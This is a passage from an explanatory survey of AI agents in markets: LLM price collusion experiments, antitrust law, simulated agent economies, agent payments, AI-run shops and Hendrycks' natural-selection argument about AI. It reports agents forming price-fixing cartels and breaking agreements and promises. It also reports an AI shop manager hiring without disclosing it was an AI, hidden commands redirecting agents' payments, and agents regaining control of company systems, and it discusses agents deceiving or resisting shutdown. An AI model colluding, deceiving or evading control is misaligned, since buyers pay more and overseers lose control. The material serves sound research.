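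Language models need no such training. In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024) put two GPT-4 agents in the same kind of market for 300 rounds. The agents could not communicate, and their instructions did not mention coordination. Because the two products differed slightly, competing sellers would charge 1.47, which is above the cost of 1. A single owner of both firms would charge 1.92, the monopoly price.

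The researchers compared two prompts that differed by a few lines. One reminded the agent that "pricing lower than your competitor will typically lead to more product sold", and it led to an average price of 1.69, about halfway between the competitive and monopoly prices. The other repeated that the agent should not undermine profitability, and it led to clearly higher prices, sometimes above the monopoly price, and to profits close to the maximum. Whenever the researchers asked, agents with either prompt said that lower prices sell more, so the prompts changed what the agents paid attention to rather than what they knew.

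A third prompt told agents to prefer earlier profits to later ones, which should make a quick price cut more attractive. But the average price stayed at 1.69, and the agents mentioned price wars more often in their plans than agents with the otherwise similar prompt. In February 2026, Fish and colleagues repeated the experiment with GPT-5.2 and the profitability prompt. The average price was 1.79, so the behaviour persisted in a newer model.

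### Private channels, public listings and simulated shops

The sellers in Anthropic's August 2026 pricing game behaved more like an ordinary cartel. There were three to eight of them, and each paid a wholesale price of 10. When they had a private channel, they began to collude almost immediately. In the first round, one agent told the others that "a price war just burns everyone's margin", and by round 3 they had explicitly agreed on price floors.

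Anthropic then removed all direct communication, and the agents matched one another's prices to the penny through a public listings board. Anthropic also calls this collusion, but matching prices are weaker evidence of it than an agreed floor. Competing sellers with the same cost also end up at the same price, and copies of one model may choose the same price independently. Distinguishing collusion from these explanations requires knowing how far the price was above 10, which Anthropic does not report.

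Agents also fix prices when they run a whole business. Andon Labs, a company that tests AI models, built Vending-Bench, a simulation in which an agent runs a vending machine business. Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2* describes the current version, in which the agent spends a simulated year ordering stock, setting prices and negotiating with suppliers, some of them dishonest. In Arena mode, several agents run competing machines at the same location. Futurism reported that Claude Opus 4.6 formed a cartel in this mode. Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* found that Claude Fable 5 was the only model to start price collusion when it competed with Opus 4.8 and GPT 5.5. In the company's other business simulations, Fable 5 formed price-fixing cartels in 9 of 12 runs. It also planned to make a competitor dependent on it for supplies so it could dictate the competitor's prices.

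A later Arena round shows how fragile an explicit agreement can be. GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Kimi K3 could email one another under pseudonyms, according to Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026). All three bought drinks at $1.50 a bottle. In the TechCrunch account that Reece (2026) quotes, Sol proposed a price floor of $2.15, the others agreed, and Sol immediately charged $2.14. It gave up one cent of a 65-cent margin for the chance to take its rivals' customers. Buyers saved only that cent at first, and Sol's price was still 64 cents above cost, so breaking a cartel does little for buyers unless the undercutting continues.

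Sellers seem to collude much more explicitly when they can talk to each other. *Emergent price fixing by LLM auction agents*, a forum post about simulated auctions with three buyers and three sellers, describes sellers using a messaging channel to negotiate and enforce price floors within eight rounds.

### How a high price can last without an agreement

Sellers can keep prices high without talking if each expects a price cut to set off a price war. Suppose n sellers with identical goods share a total profit of Π per round, and δ is the chance that another round follows. A seller that keeps to the high price earns Π/n in every round. A seller that undercuts earns almost all of Π once and then nothing, because its rivals drop to cost for good. Keeping the high price pays better if

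$$\frac{\Pi/n}{1-\delta} > \Pi, \quad \text{that is, if } \delta > 1 - \frac{1}{n}$$

The chance of another round has to be above 50% with two sellers, 80% with five and 87.5% with eight. Each seller also has to see its rivals' prices, or it can't tell that someone has undercut it. The public board in Anthropic's game showed those prices.

Fish and colleagues found evidence that expected retaliation affects language models' prices. They rewound their simulations to an earlier round and replaced an agent's written plan with a sentence about avoiding price wars. The agent's next price rose on average by about 5% of the markup that a monopolist would charge. Sentences about undercutting lowered it by about as much. The effect is small, but it shows that the written plans influenced prices.

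Other evidence suggests that the agents often stop adjusting their prices. In *Who Leads and Who Collects*, Lee (2026) had four sellers set prices for 200 rounds without communicating, using cheap models from four companies. Claude Haiku 4.5 sellers cut their prices in response to about half of new undercuts during the first 30 rounds, but only 18% afterwards. For Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, the later figure was 22%. A rival could therefore undercut these sellers by a few cents with little risk. Prices stayed high partly because the sellers had stopped reacting, which leaves even less evidence of an agreement than a threat does.

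The software around a model can also affect whether prices stay high. In *How language model agents reshape price competition*, Bichler, Hierhager and colleagues (2026) studied agents selling identical goods, the setting where competition is harshest. They first paired seven standard learning programs in every combination. Excluding pairings that involved one of the programs, 20 of the remaining 21 ended with prices near cost. Language-model agents could keep prices high when they chose a price each round after reading the full price history, including their rival's prices. Agents that worked from a summary of their own profits, and only periodically updated a set of probabilities for different prices, moved towards cost. An inspector who read only the prompt and the model's name could miss this difference.

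### Evidence that collusion is fragile

Lee tested whether using different models would break up a shared habit. In the table, 0% means sellers earned the competitive profit and 100% means they earned the monopoly profit. The competitive price was 1.33 and the monopoly price was 2.05.

| Four sellers | Share of possible gain from collusion | Average price |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 79% | 1.91 |
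| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 72% | 2.29 |
| DeepSeek Flash | 24% | 1.51 |
| GPT-5 nano | −15% | 2.62 |
| Two Gemini, two Claude | 92% | 2.08 |
| Two Claude, two DeepSeek | 33% | 1.56 |
| One of each | 2% | 1.41 |

Mixing models did not reliably protect buyers. Mixed markets were not significantly less collusive than markets with a single model, and the combination of Gemini and Claude was the most collusive of all. Only the market with all four models was much more competitive. A gap that large would arise by chance about 2% of the time, or about 12% after correcting for the number of mixed markets Lee tested, so even this result is tentative. Lee also used each developer's cheapest model, with reasoning turned off or set to the minimum.

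Keppo, Li and colleagues (2026), in *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion*, are more optimistic that differences between sellers help keep prices down. Two patient agents based on DeepSeek-R1 charged 22% more than the competitive price. The figure fell to 10% when one of them cared only about immediate profit, and to 7% when one had less access to its rival's past prices. When a language model faced a Q-learning program, prices were only 2–8% above the competitive level. But a difference in size between two models had almost no effect, because the smaller model followed the larger one's lead.

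Prices also fell as Keppo and colleagues added more sellers, though not at first. They were 36% above the competitive level with three sellers, 11% with four and 3% with five. This fits the calculation above, but it may not hold for other models. Lee's four DeepSeek sellers charged about 13% above the competitive price, close to Keppo and colleagues' 11%, but the four Claude sellers charged over 40% above it. Anthropic also reports collusion in groups of up to eight. Five sellers may therefore not always be enough to bring prices close to the competitive level.

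Sellers with different costs can find it harder to agree on a single price, but the difference can also give them a way to split a market. In *Strategic Collusion of LLM Agents* (2024), agents chose quantities of two goods instead of prices, and they divided the market. Lee explains that the firms' costs differed and that each withdrew from the good its rival could make more cheaply. When Fish and colleagues varied quality instead of cost, both sellers still charged more than the competitive price.

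The evidence conflicts on whether instructing agents not to collude works. Keppo and colleagues found that GPT-5 mini agents were sensitive to prompts telling them to avoid collusion. Lee cites another 2026 experiment, by Bracale Syrnikov and co-authors, in which a ban written into the prompt did not reduce collusion, but outside enforcement did. That experiment also included GPT-5 mini among its three models, so the choice of model cannot fully explain the difference. The type of market might, because the sellers in the second experiment chose quantities instead of prices. A seller who relies on a prompt to prevent collusion would need to test it with the particular model and market.

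There is little evidence from real shops so far. Delta and other airlines have adopted generative AI pricing tools, but Keppo and colleagues consider such uses too recent to have produced large-scale public data. Lee cites a study of older pricing software at German petrol stations, where margins rose after both local competitors had adopted the software, but not when only one had.

### What US law treats as an agreement

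Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main US law against price-fixing, requires an agreement. Two firms do not break it merely by separately deciding to charge a high price. In a May 2026 speech, Daniel Glad, who leads criminal antitrust enforcement at the Department of Justice, explained how prosecutors apply this requirement to software. The law firm DLA Piper's *Old Crime, New Code* (2026) calls the speech the clearest preview yet of criminal enforcement in this area, though it does not bind the courts.

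Glad's *Old Crime, New Code* focuses on competitors that use the same pricing software. The arrangement resembles a wheel, with the software company as the hub and its customers as the spokes. Contracts between the hub and each spoke can be lawful, so prosecutors need to show a rim, which is an agreement among the competitors themselves. They might, for example, share an understanding that each one's confidential data will help set the others' prices. In December 2024, a court in Seattle allowed a claim of this kind against the software company Yardi. Courts dismissed two similar cases about hotel prices, mainly because the plaintiffs had not alleged such an agreement.

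The government's settlement with RealPage, which makes software for setting rents, follows the same reasoning. Under the November 2025 judgment, RealPage may use only rental data that is at least a year old, may not report rents for any area smaller than a state, and must accept a court-appointed monitor. It may still sell pricing software, because the government objected to competitors pooling private information.

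Agents that match prices on a public board seem to fall outside this approach. They share no confidential data and exchange no promises, yet their buyers could lose as much as buyers facing a cartel. The agents in Anthropic's private channel made an explicit agreement, but it is less clear who would be responsible for it. Glad said that intent depends on what people knew and what they did with that knowledge. That standard covers an executive who sends an agent to fix prices, but it is harder to apply to a shopkeeper who asks an agent to make a profit and never reads its messages. Glad warned that "The model did it" is no defence, but also said he was not previewing a theory for bringing charges.

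Such a shopkeeper could act in good faith and still take part in collusion. Fish and colleagues asked ChatGPT, running GPT-4, whether it would lead a merchant to collude. It answered that it would not, but GPT-4 kept prices high in their main experiment. Punishing whoever raised the price could also miss the firm that gained most. In Lee's mixed markets, Gemini tended to set the high price, but Claude and DeepSeek sellers charged a few cents less and earned more.

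### Whose interests the agents work against

The agents in these experiments mostly did what their owners asked, so the harm fell on other people. This can still count as divergence under the definition used here, because those affected include buyers, who want lower prices. But sellers and buyers wanted different things long before AI, and human cartels cause the same kind of loss. Pricing agents create a new risk that sellers will end up in something like a cartel without any of them choosing to join one.

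The experiments differ in how much of the high price came from interaction. The price floors in Anthropic's private channel clearly came from interaction, because the agents negotiated them. In Lee's markets, every Claude seller opened at 2.50 and every Gemini seller at 3.00, both above the monopoly level, before seeing any rival's price. Contact with rivals then lowered prices, and the group determined where they stopped falling.

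It is also unclear whether a high price would last if the sellers changed. Lee and Fish and colleagues both kept the same sellers throughout each run. A new seller that could read the price history might adopt the going price, as later agents on the German wikis adopted the wording they found there. It might instead undercut the others, as Sol did in the vending simulation.

Owners do not always benefit either. Prices set by Lee's GPT-5 nano sellers usually drifted above the monopoly price, and so many buyers stopped buying that the firms earned less on average than they would have under competition. In four of the 20 runs with only Gemini sellers, the price stayed at the opening 3.00 and each firm earned less than half the competitive profit. The agents described this as a stable cooperative equilibrium that no firm had a reason to leave.

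## Agents that produce, trade and hold money

The sellers in the pricing experiments began with goods, customers and an order to make a profit. In *AI Agent Economics*, Zhang and Shang (2026) examined whether agents that had paid work, scarce resources and lasting consequences would trade, lend or bargain without economic instructions.

### Six agents and three puzzles a day

Zhang and Shang ran 24 small worlds, each with six copies of a GPT or DeepSeek model, for up to 25 days. Every agent began with 38 units of energy. It lost 3 units a day and another 0.08 each time it called its model, and it dropped out when it had none left. New energy came only from solving cybersecurity puzzles, each worth 14, 22 or 34 units. Three puzzles were available each day, and each could go to only one agent. Agents could also send messages, transfer energy, stand for election and vote.

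Agents could have earned enough energy from puzzles to keep running. In the 12 worlds of the main experiment, each agent used just under 5 units a day on average, so a group of six needed about 29 units a day, and three solved puzzles earned 70. But agents solved only 62 puzzles across all 12 worlds, nearly all of them the easiest kind, and earned about a quarter of the energy they used. They lasted 11 days on average, about three days longer than they would have on their starting energy alone.

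In six of these worlds, the winner of an election decided who got the puzzles. In the other six, the winner had only a title, and the software handed out puzzles at random. In another 12 worlds, the winner also decided who got the puzzles, but one other feature was different.

| Type of world | Worlds | Energy transfers | Loans | Promises of puzzles | Votes traded for puzzles |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
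| Winner assigns puzzles | 6 | 52 | 13 | 10 | 3 |
| Winner has only a title | 6 | 34 | 5 | 0 | 0 |
| No instruction to survive | 4 | 46 | 1 | 6 | 0 |
| Neutral symbols for political words | 4 | 47 | 1 | 2 | 0 |
| Energy has no consequences | 4 | 1 | 0 | 36 | 5 |

The 86 transfers in the main experiment averaged 1.6 units of energy, about half the daily charge. But in 30 cases, the recipient had too little energy for the next charge before the transfer and survived that charge afterward. Zhang and Shang counted a transfer as a loan only if the messages mentioned a debt and energy flowed back within a day. They also checked whether agents kept their promises. One agent promised another a puzzle in return for its support in an election, but after winning, it gave the puzzles to three others and later admitted, "I made you a promise and I broke it".

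Trade varied widely between worlds. Two worlds in the main experiment had no transfers, while two GPT worlds accounted for at least 39 of the 86 transfers and 12 of the 18 loans. DeepSeek agents made at least seven of the eight vote trades. The kind of economy that developed seems to have depended on the model, and perhaps on chance, as well as on the rules.

To test the effect of political power, Zhang and Shang measured inequality over the T days of a world:

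$$D = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\frac{G_A(t)+G_E(t)}{2}$$

G_A measures inequality in how many puzzles agents had received, and G_E measures inequality in their energy. Both are Gini coefficients, which are 0 when everyone has the same amount and approach 1 when one agent has everything. Letting the winner assign puzzles raised D by 0.085. Nearly all of this increase came from G_E, which rose by 0.149, while G_A rose by 0.020. Agents that had dropped out counted as having no energy, so G_E also rises when some agents outlast others. The result only just met the standard of evidence the researchers had set in advance (p = 0.025).

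Winners with real power gave themselves more of the work, but they also made the system run better. There were fewer days when nobody received a puzzle, and the longest time an agent went without one was shorter.

### Did the set-up already imply trade?

Zhang and Shang supplied much of the economy from the start, including the currency, a way to transfer it, elections and an office that controlled scarce work. The agents did not invent money or government, and they did not specialize in making different goods. Loans and vote trades are better evidence of emergence, because no tool existed for either. Agents had to combine messages, votes and transfers, and another agent had to accept the offer. However, they could have learned both practices from human writing.

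In the worlds where energy had no consequences, agents made one transfer, compared with 41 in the matching worlds where energy kept them running. They had the same tools and could still see and transfer their balances, so they were not simply acting out a story about traders. Promises of puzzles became more common when energy had no consequences, partly because every agent survived all 25 days and had more elections to run in.

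Zhang and Shang also conclude that trade needs production, because six agents in a separate world without puzzles exchanged 83 messages but no energy. This is weak evidence. Those agents used up their fixed allowance of model calls before they ran out of energy, so none of them needed a gift. Two of the 12 main worlds also had no transfers, so a single world without puzzles could have had none by chance.

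### Payments between software and sellers

Outside the laboratory, agents can already buy things without a person approving each purchase. The most widely used system is x402, which Coinbase, a cryptocurrency exchange, introduced in May 2025. When an agent requests data or a service, the seller's server replies with a price, a payment address and the long-unused web status code 402, "Payment Required". The agent's wallet signs a payment in a stablecoin, a digital token tied to the dollar, and the server provides what the agent requested. The agent doesn't need an account with the seller.

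Card payments suit such purchases badly because each one carries a fixed fee of roughly 30 cents. In a report produced with Coinbase, the crypto trading firm Keyrock found that 76% of x402 payments were smaller than that fee. Stripe and Tempo offer a similar system called MPP, and card companies are developing their own. Visa's *Agentic payments from the ground up* acknowledges that there is no settled way to reverse a payment that went wrong after passing through a chain of agents.

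The sums are small. TRM Labs, a blockchain analytics company, counted about $52.7 million in 198.9 million x402 payments since May 2025, or about 26 cents each. Its competitor Chainalysis put the total at over $50 million, according to FintecDaily's *1.38 亿笔链上支付之后，AI Agent 到底在买什么？* (2026). The largest category was model inference, in which the buyer pays for a language model's response to a prompt. Data and search services came next.

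Even these totals overstate what agents buy, because ordinary scripts can use x402 and people can send payments to themselves. Ling, Zhou and colleagues (2026) warn in *How Agentic Is Agentic Commerce?* that the number of payments is not a reliable measure of adoption, because an interested party can make payments just to raise it.

Bitquery, a blockchain data company, found signs of this problem when it examined 18.3 million payments from August 2026. One wallet had sent 13.2 million payments to a single address over 52 days. On another network, 5.7 million payments of exactly one cent each circulated among a few hundred addresses. If the first wallet paid at a steady rate, these two sets of payments made up about three quarters of August's total. They could come from tests, attempts to inflate the figures or a few very busy customers, but they are not evidence of a broad market.

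Dollar totals can also mislead. Bitquery's total for August was $2.59 billion, but only $317 million without one contract unrelated to agents. Even the lower figure is six times what TRM Labs has counted since May 2025. The companies presumably count different kinds of transfer, and TRM Labs includes only payments through known x402 processors.

Trade between agents appears to be smaller still. ASPERN's *Agent-rail traffic, day by day*, from a little-known tracking site, put all payments ever settled between agents at about $1.0 million in late October 2026. The site could name the agent behind only 584 of 39,843 paying addresses, and about half of those addresses had paid only once. Large balances do not necessarily come from trade. Truth Terminal's wealth, for example, came from gifts and speculative tokens.

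### Shops with an AI manager

In 2025, Anthropic and Andon Labs tested whether an agent could earn money from physical goods by putting a Claude model, named Claudius, in charge of a vending machine in Anthropic's office. According to Willison's *Project Vend*, its instructions were to generate profits, and it would go bankrupt if its balance fell below zero. Claudius lost money at first, partly because Anthropic's staff talked it into selling tungsten cubes below cost.

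Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) reports that the shop run by its AI agent, Claudius, had largely stopped making weekly losses by the end of a second phase. Claudius had moved to newer models, could always see what it had paid for its stock, and had instructions to check prices and delivery times before making an offer. People still delivered the goods, stocked the shelves and checked purchases.

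Adding an agent as chief executive was less useful. The chief executive ran on the same model as Claudius and approved lenient treatment of customers about eight times as often as it refused. Discounts fell by about 80%, but refunds tripled. The two agents also sometimes spent the night writing to each other about "eternal transcendence", much as copies of Claude had done when Anthropic left them to talk without a task.

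Claudius remained easy to exploit. It tried to hire a staff member as a security officer for $10 an hour, well below California's minimum wage, until someone pointed out that it had no authority to employ people. Reporters at the Wall Street Journal manipulated the vending agent into giving away its entire stock, according to Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026).

Another of Andon Labs' agents, Luna, did hire people. Observer's *Meet Luna, an A.I. Agent Managing a Brick-and-Mortar Store* (2026) says the company gave Luna $100,000 and a corporate credit card to run Andon Market, a shop in San Francisco. SFist's *New Boutique in SF’s Cow Hollow Is Completely Run by AI* (2026) reports that Luna advertised on the job site Indeed and interviewed applicants, but did not tell them at the outset that an AI would be their only boss. Andon Labs is the legal employer and guarantees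 the workers' pay, so an error by Luna should not cost anyone their wages.

After four months, the shop was down $62,000, according to Entrepreneur's *They Gave an AI Bot a Storefront, 3 Employees and $100,000*. Luna approved every request for time off, including some that forced the shop to close. It also posted an employee's salary in a public channel and often messaged staff at night. In August, it dismissed a worker who had been late for 17 of 23 shifts. Stan (2026) reports in *An AI store manager just fired its first human worker* that Luna had forgotten the lateness policy it had written and needed a reminder.

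Andon Labs says it runs the shop to learn what agents can manage, not to make money, so these losses may be worthwhile to the company. PYMNTS's *Andon Labs Handed an AI a Café and Business Boomed* (2026) gives a more favourable account of a Stockholm café run by another Andon Labs agent, but covers only about two weeks.

### Who gains when agents bargain for people?

In December 2025, 69 Anthropic employees let Claude agents buy and sell their belongings. Claude first interviewed each person about what they wanted to trade and at what price. The agents then bargained, and nobody could step in or approve a deal. Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) reports 186 deals worth just over $4,000. Participants rated the deals as fair on average, and 46% said they would pay for such a service.

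Anthropic also ran three other versions of the market to compare models. In two of them, each person had an even chance of getting Claude Opus 4.5, the company's best model at the time, or the smaller Haiku 4.5. People with Opus completed about two more deals than people with Haiku. Across all four versions, an Opus seller got $2.68 more for the same item and an Opus buyer paid $2.45 less (the average price was about $20). Opus sold a broken bicycle for $65 in one version, and Haiku sold it to the same buyer for $38 in another.

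Participants hardly noticed the difference. They rated deals by the two models as equally fair. Of the 28 people who had Opus in one mixed market and Haiku in the other, 17 preferred Opus's results and 11 preferred Haiku's. A split at least that uneven would occur by chance about a third of the time. Some people may have cared more about which items they got than about a few dollars. The finding is still a concern for larger purchases, because people who don't notice a bad deal have no reason to change agents.

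Telling an agent to bargain aggressively made no significant difference to prices once Anthropic accounted for the higher asking prices set by sellers who did so. The choice of model mattered more than the owner's instructions, though the market was small and its participants were colleagues.

Customers face other risks when a business also uses an agent. Bansal, Hua and colleagues (2025), in *Magentic Marketplace*, describe a simulated market, built mainly by Microsoft researchers, with up to 100 customer agents and 300 agents for restaurants or building contractors. A customer's agent searched for businesses, asked about prices and services, received offers and paid. The benefit to the customer was

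$$U = V \times F - P$$

where V is the value of having the request met, P is the price, and F is 1 if the purchase meets every requirement and 0 otherwise. The researchers set V at twice the average price of the items. A customer who wants live music and a meal that usually costs $20 therefore gains $22 from an $18 meal at a restaurant with music, but loses $18 if the restaurant has none.

When the software supplied the three best matches, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash came close to the best possible result for customers. They did worse when they had to search for matches themselves. As the number of search results rose from 3 to 100, the total benefit to customers fell by 4% with GPT-4o, 44% with GPT-5 and 65% with Claude Sonnet 4. Using a newer model did not guarantee protection against this loss, though GPT-5 ran with minimal reasoning, so the test does not show how well it could have done.

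Agents also tended to take the first offer they received. Depending on the model and market, they chose it 60–100% of the time, and they hardly ever chose the third. This doesn't hurt customers when the offers are equal, but when they differ, it gives a fast business an advantage over a cheaper or better one. Bansal and colleagues suggest that businesses could end up competing on response speed instead of price or quality.

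More capable models were generally better at resisting dishonest sellers. The researchers added fake awards, invented reviews and hidden commands to some business descriptions. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was almost unaffected, but hidden commands often redirected all payments from GPT-4o and two smaller open models to the dishonest business. These models all date from 2025 or earlier. The market was also static, so agents could not learn which sellers had cheated them.

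### What agents would need to keep themselves running

In these trials, people set up the agents to serve customers or owners. Yang and Zhai (2025), in *Ten Principles of AI Agent Economics*, contrast such agents with survival-driven ones, which would use their own resources to keep themselves running. They expect survival-driven agents to remain uncommon because of their limited economic use and considerable risks. Those drawbacks give companies a reason not to build them, but would not stop a careless or malicious owner. Survival-driven agents would need property, an income, a way to buy computing and a way to replace any that fail.

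Agents can control money without owning it. A wallet lets software spend without human approval, but whoever runs the software can usually shut it down or take the wallet's key. People also hold the legal rights to the physical businesses. Andon Labs signed the leases for Luna's shop and the Stockholm café, and it employs Luna's staff. In Project Deal, one employee let Claude buy itself a present, and it chose 19 ping-pong balls for $3. Anthropic keeps them in its office on Claude's behalf.

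Earning income is harder. Luna has lost money, Claudius needed people to handle its goods, and Zhang and Shang's agents earned far less than they spent, even though there was enough paid work. More capable agents might have solved more puzzles, but in a real market they would also have to find customers and compete with other sellers.

Agents are closest to meeting the requirement of buying computing, since they can already pay for model inference without an account. They would also need somewhere to run their own software and store their memory, and a supplier willing to serve them. Agents might take these resources instead of buying them. In July, OpenAI's agents regained control of part of the company's systems without paying anyone.

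Replacing an agent still depends almost entirely on people. Zhang and Shang's agents could not add new members, and the agent that Emergence World's survivors voted to create never appeared. When Claudius did badly, Anthropic and Andon Labs gave it a newer model and better tools. An agent could in principle copy its instructions and memory to another machine and pay for a model to run them, but the developer of a commercial model could withdraw it or refuse access. An agent that ran an open-weight model, whose files anyone can download, would avoid this dependence but would still need a computer.

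## Why competition might pull agent populations away from human interests

Agents still depend on people to copy and replace them, so people decide which agents become common. Hendrycks (2023), in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*, argues that this protects people less than it seems to. Competing companies and armies will keep whichever agents help them win, and some traits that help an agent win are bad for people.

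### The selection argument, premise by premise

Hendrycks, who works at the research non-profit Center for AI Safety, starts from the biologist Richard Lewontin's three conditions for natural selection. None of them requires genes, so they can also apply to ideas, web browsers or AI agents.

The members of a population must differ. Hendrycks expects users to adapt agents to their own purposes and set different limits on them. One company might tell its agent "don't break the law", while a less responsible one might say "don't get caught breaking the law".

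Later members must also resemble earlier ones. Agents easily meet this condition because developers build new versions from old ones and reuse data and training methods. Agents can also imitate one another, so a habit can persist even if nobody copies the model that started it.

Finally, some variants must spread faster than others because of their traits. An agent can spread by being useful, but also by appearing more useful than it is, being hard to switch off, or gaining influence over money and people. An agent with the looser instruction can do everything the stricter agent can, and can also break the law when nobody is likely to notice. Hendrycks therefore expects the agent with the looser instruction to do better in general.

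He concludes that the most influential agents will probably be selfish, by which he means that they spread their own information at the expense of others, whether or not they intend to. An agent that puts someone out of work by automating a task counts as selfish, even if it did just what its owner wanted. This broad definition makes the conclusion easier to reach but less alarming. A narrower and more worrying claim is that agents that deceive people, resist shutdown or gather power will spread faster than agents that don't.

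The Cooperative AI Foundation's 2025 report *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* lists selection pressures among seven risk factors, because training and the choices of people who deploy agents can favour undesirable behaviour. Another factor is emergent agency, where a group of agents has goals or abilities that no member has alone. OpenAI's message board of July 2026 is a possible case, since METR thinks the agents there achieved things as a group that a single agent of similar ability probably could not. The two risks could combine if companies copied whole teams of agents that performed well, because tests of individual members might miss what the team does.

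### The Price equation

Biologists can describe selection with an equation that George Price devised around 1970. Gardner (2020), in *Price's equation made clear*, explains that it splits the change in a population's average trait into two parts:

$$\Delta \bar{z} = \operatorname{Cov}(w, z) + \operatorname{E}(w\,\Delta z)$$

Here z is how much of the trait a member has, and z̄ is the average. A member's fitness, w, is its contribution to the next generation relative to the average member's, and Δz is the difference in the trait between a member and its offspring. The first term is selection, which raises the average if members with more of the trait leave more copies. The second is transmission, which changes the average if copies differ from their originals.

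Suppose 1% of agents exaggerate their results, and owners copy them more often because of it. The number of exaggerators grows by 5% a cycle and the number of honest agents by 2%. Let z be 1 for an exaggerator and 0 for an honest agent, so that z̄ is the exaggerators' share. If copies are exact, the transmission term is zero. The whole population grows by 2.03%, so an exaggerator's fitness is 1.05/1.0203, or about 1.029. The selection term is then 0.01 × 0.029, or about 0.0003, so one cycle raises the exaggerators' share from 1% to only 1.03%.

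This small advantage compounds. There is one exaggerator for every 99 honest agents at the start, and the ratio grows by a factor of 1.05/1.02 each cycle. The two types are equally common when

$$\left(\frac{1.05}{1.02}\right)^{t} = 99, \qquad t = \frac{\ln 99}{\ln(1.05/1.02)} \approx 159$$

The 159 cycles take about three years if each lasts a week, but longer than anyone's career if each lasts a year. The number of honest agents never falls during that time and ends 23 times as high as it started, so an observer who counted only honest agents would see nothing wrong.

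The equation follows from the definitions of its terms and holds whatever happens to a population, so Gardner stresses that it is not a prediction. Hendrycks goes further with this kind of reasoning, writing that Lewontin's conditions take AI risk out of the realm of speculation. The conditions suggest that selection will act on agents, but they don't determine its direction. If z measures how well an agent serves people, the argument holds only if z and w have a negative covariance, and only evidence about real developers and markets can establish that. Existing experiments offer little help. In the donor game, for example, newcomers rewrote the strategies they inherited, so the changes in generosity may have come from transmission rather than selection.

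### Retraining, withdrawal and what buyers choose

Developers can control part of the transmission term. Suppose that in each cycle they find some of the exaggerators and retrain them to be honest. Because exaggerators grow only slightly faster than honest agents, retraining 3% of them per cycle is enough to make their share fall, as long as developers keep doing it. If developers retrain only 2%, the exaggerators' share rises from 1% but levels off at 30%.

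Retraining agents that exaggerate is probably the best answer to Hendrycks, but it depends on identifying them. He argues that agents can hide a trait if they understand when people are checking them. Retraining would then remove the agents that exaggerate clumsily and leave the ones that do it well. Competitors that spend nothing on retraining may also gain customers.

Developers can withdraw a whole model instead of searching for individual agents. Hendrycks predicted in 2023 that people would object to losing charming AIs, as GPT-4o's users later did. Their protests delayed the model's withdrawal by about six months but did not prevent it.

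Companies can act against a trait that sells, even if competition makes that costly. OpenAI, for example, withdrew its sycophantic GPT-4o update, although plenty of users presumably enjoy flattery. Hendrycks therefore goes too far when he also argues that people's choices are mostly products of competition, so nearly all industrial AI development already proceeds by natural selection.

Buyers give developers a reason to do so, since few people would knowingly pay for an agent that lies to them. But buyers can only reject faults they notice. In Anthropic's Project Deal, people with the weaker model got worse prices but rated their deals just as fair. Buyers also have little reason to reject an agent whose harm falls on someone else. A pricing agent that keeps prices high is useful to a shopkeeper, but the shop's customers pay more. Buyers' choices should therefore remove agents that visibly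 fail their owners much sooner than agents that collude on their owners' behalf.

According to Hendrycks, anyone who thinks selection will be weak has to argue all of the following: agents will adapt slowly, there will be few different kinds, and there will be little competition. Many of today's agents run on a few companies' models, which limits the variety of models. But their instructions and memories vary much more, and owners can change these without any training.

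### Cooperation that may leave people out

Competition can also reward cooperation, because an agent that keeps its word should find more partners than one that cheats. Hendrycks accepts that cooperation could develop among agents but doubts that it would extend to people.

He bases this on how biologists explain cooperation. Reciprocity, or the exchange of favours, lasts only while both sides have something to offer, which is why people often cooperate with one another but rarely with ravens. Kin selection favours helping relatives because they carry many of the same traits, and an agent has far more in common with its own copies than with any human. Group selection favours groups whose members help one another, but it can make them more hostile to outsiders. A group of agents that has to wait for people might also lose to faster groups.

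More intelligent agents might reason better about morality, but Hendrycks points out that this would protect people only if reason can discover moral truths, acting on those truths is good for humans, and agents that know them also follow them. Even an agent with a familiar moral theory could be dangerous. If it wanted to maximise pleasure, for example, it might conclude that AIs could produce more of it than people could with the same space and energy.

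Reciprocity favours people more than Hendrycks suggests, at least for now, because people control the electricity, computers, money and legal permission that agents need. An agent that harms the people it depends on risks losing these resources. Much of the disagreement is therefore about how long people will keep control of what agents, or the companies running them, cannot do without.

### Gradual disempowerment

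*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that people could lose that bargaining position even if no agent is hostile. Economies, cultures and states serve people partly because people deliberately influence them, for instance by voting or boycotting a company, and partly because they could not function without human work and thought. According to the paper, this dependence is easy to underestimate because nobody has ever seen a society without it.

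In the United States, wages and other payments for labour have made up about 60% of GDP for over a century, and consumer spending makes up about 70%. Companies pay workers, who spend the money on things they want, so companies produce those things. A café's customers can buy coffee mainly because employers needed their work. If agents do that work more cheaply, a company that keeps its human staff may lose business to one that replaces them. People also have less reason to train for jobs that agents may soon do, which makes companies depend on agents sooner. Rising wages would not mean that workers are safe from replacement. In a simple model that Kulveit and colleagues present, wages grow at first and then collapse before automation is complete.

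They distinguish between relative and absolute disempowerment. In relative disempowerment, people may become richer while a growing part of the economy serves other purposes. To use the growth rates from the exaggeration example, suppose agents directed 1% of all spending, and this part grew by 5% a year while the rest grew by 2%. Agents would direct half of all spending after 159 years, when people would be spending 23 times as much as before. If the agents' part grew by 30% a year instead, it would reach half in about 19 years. In absolute disempowerment, people struggle to afford necessities, for example because AI systems outbid them for land and energy.

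Culture has also depended on people to spread it. Customs and ideologies that ruined their followers often disappeared with them, which limited how harmful they could become. That limit would weaken if agents could keep an ideology going by themselves. Kulveit and colleagues give the early example of Sydney, a volatile and sometimes hostile persona that emerged in Microsoft's Bing chatbot in 2023. Users and journalists published its conversations, which ended up in the training data of later models. A few lines of prompting could then produce similar behaviour in one of Meta's Llama models. The harm was small, and people did most of the spreading, as they did with the spiral personas.

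Forecasts about culture deserve particular caution. Guilbeault, Srinivasa Desikan and Evans (2026) argue in *Artificial Intelligence and the New Science of Culture* that cultural change becomes harder to predict as the models researchers use to measure a culture also begin to act within it.

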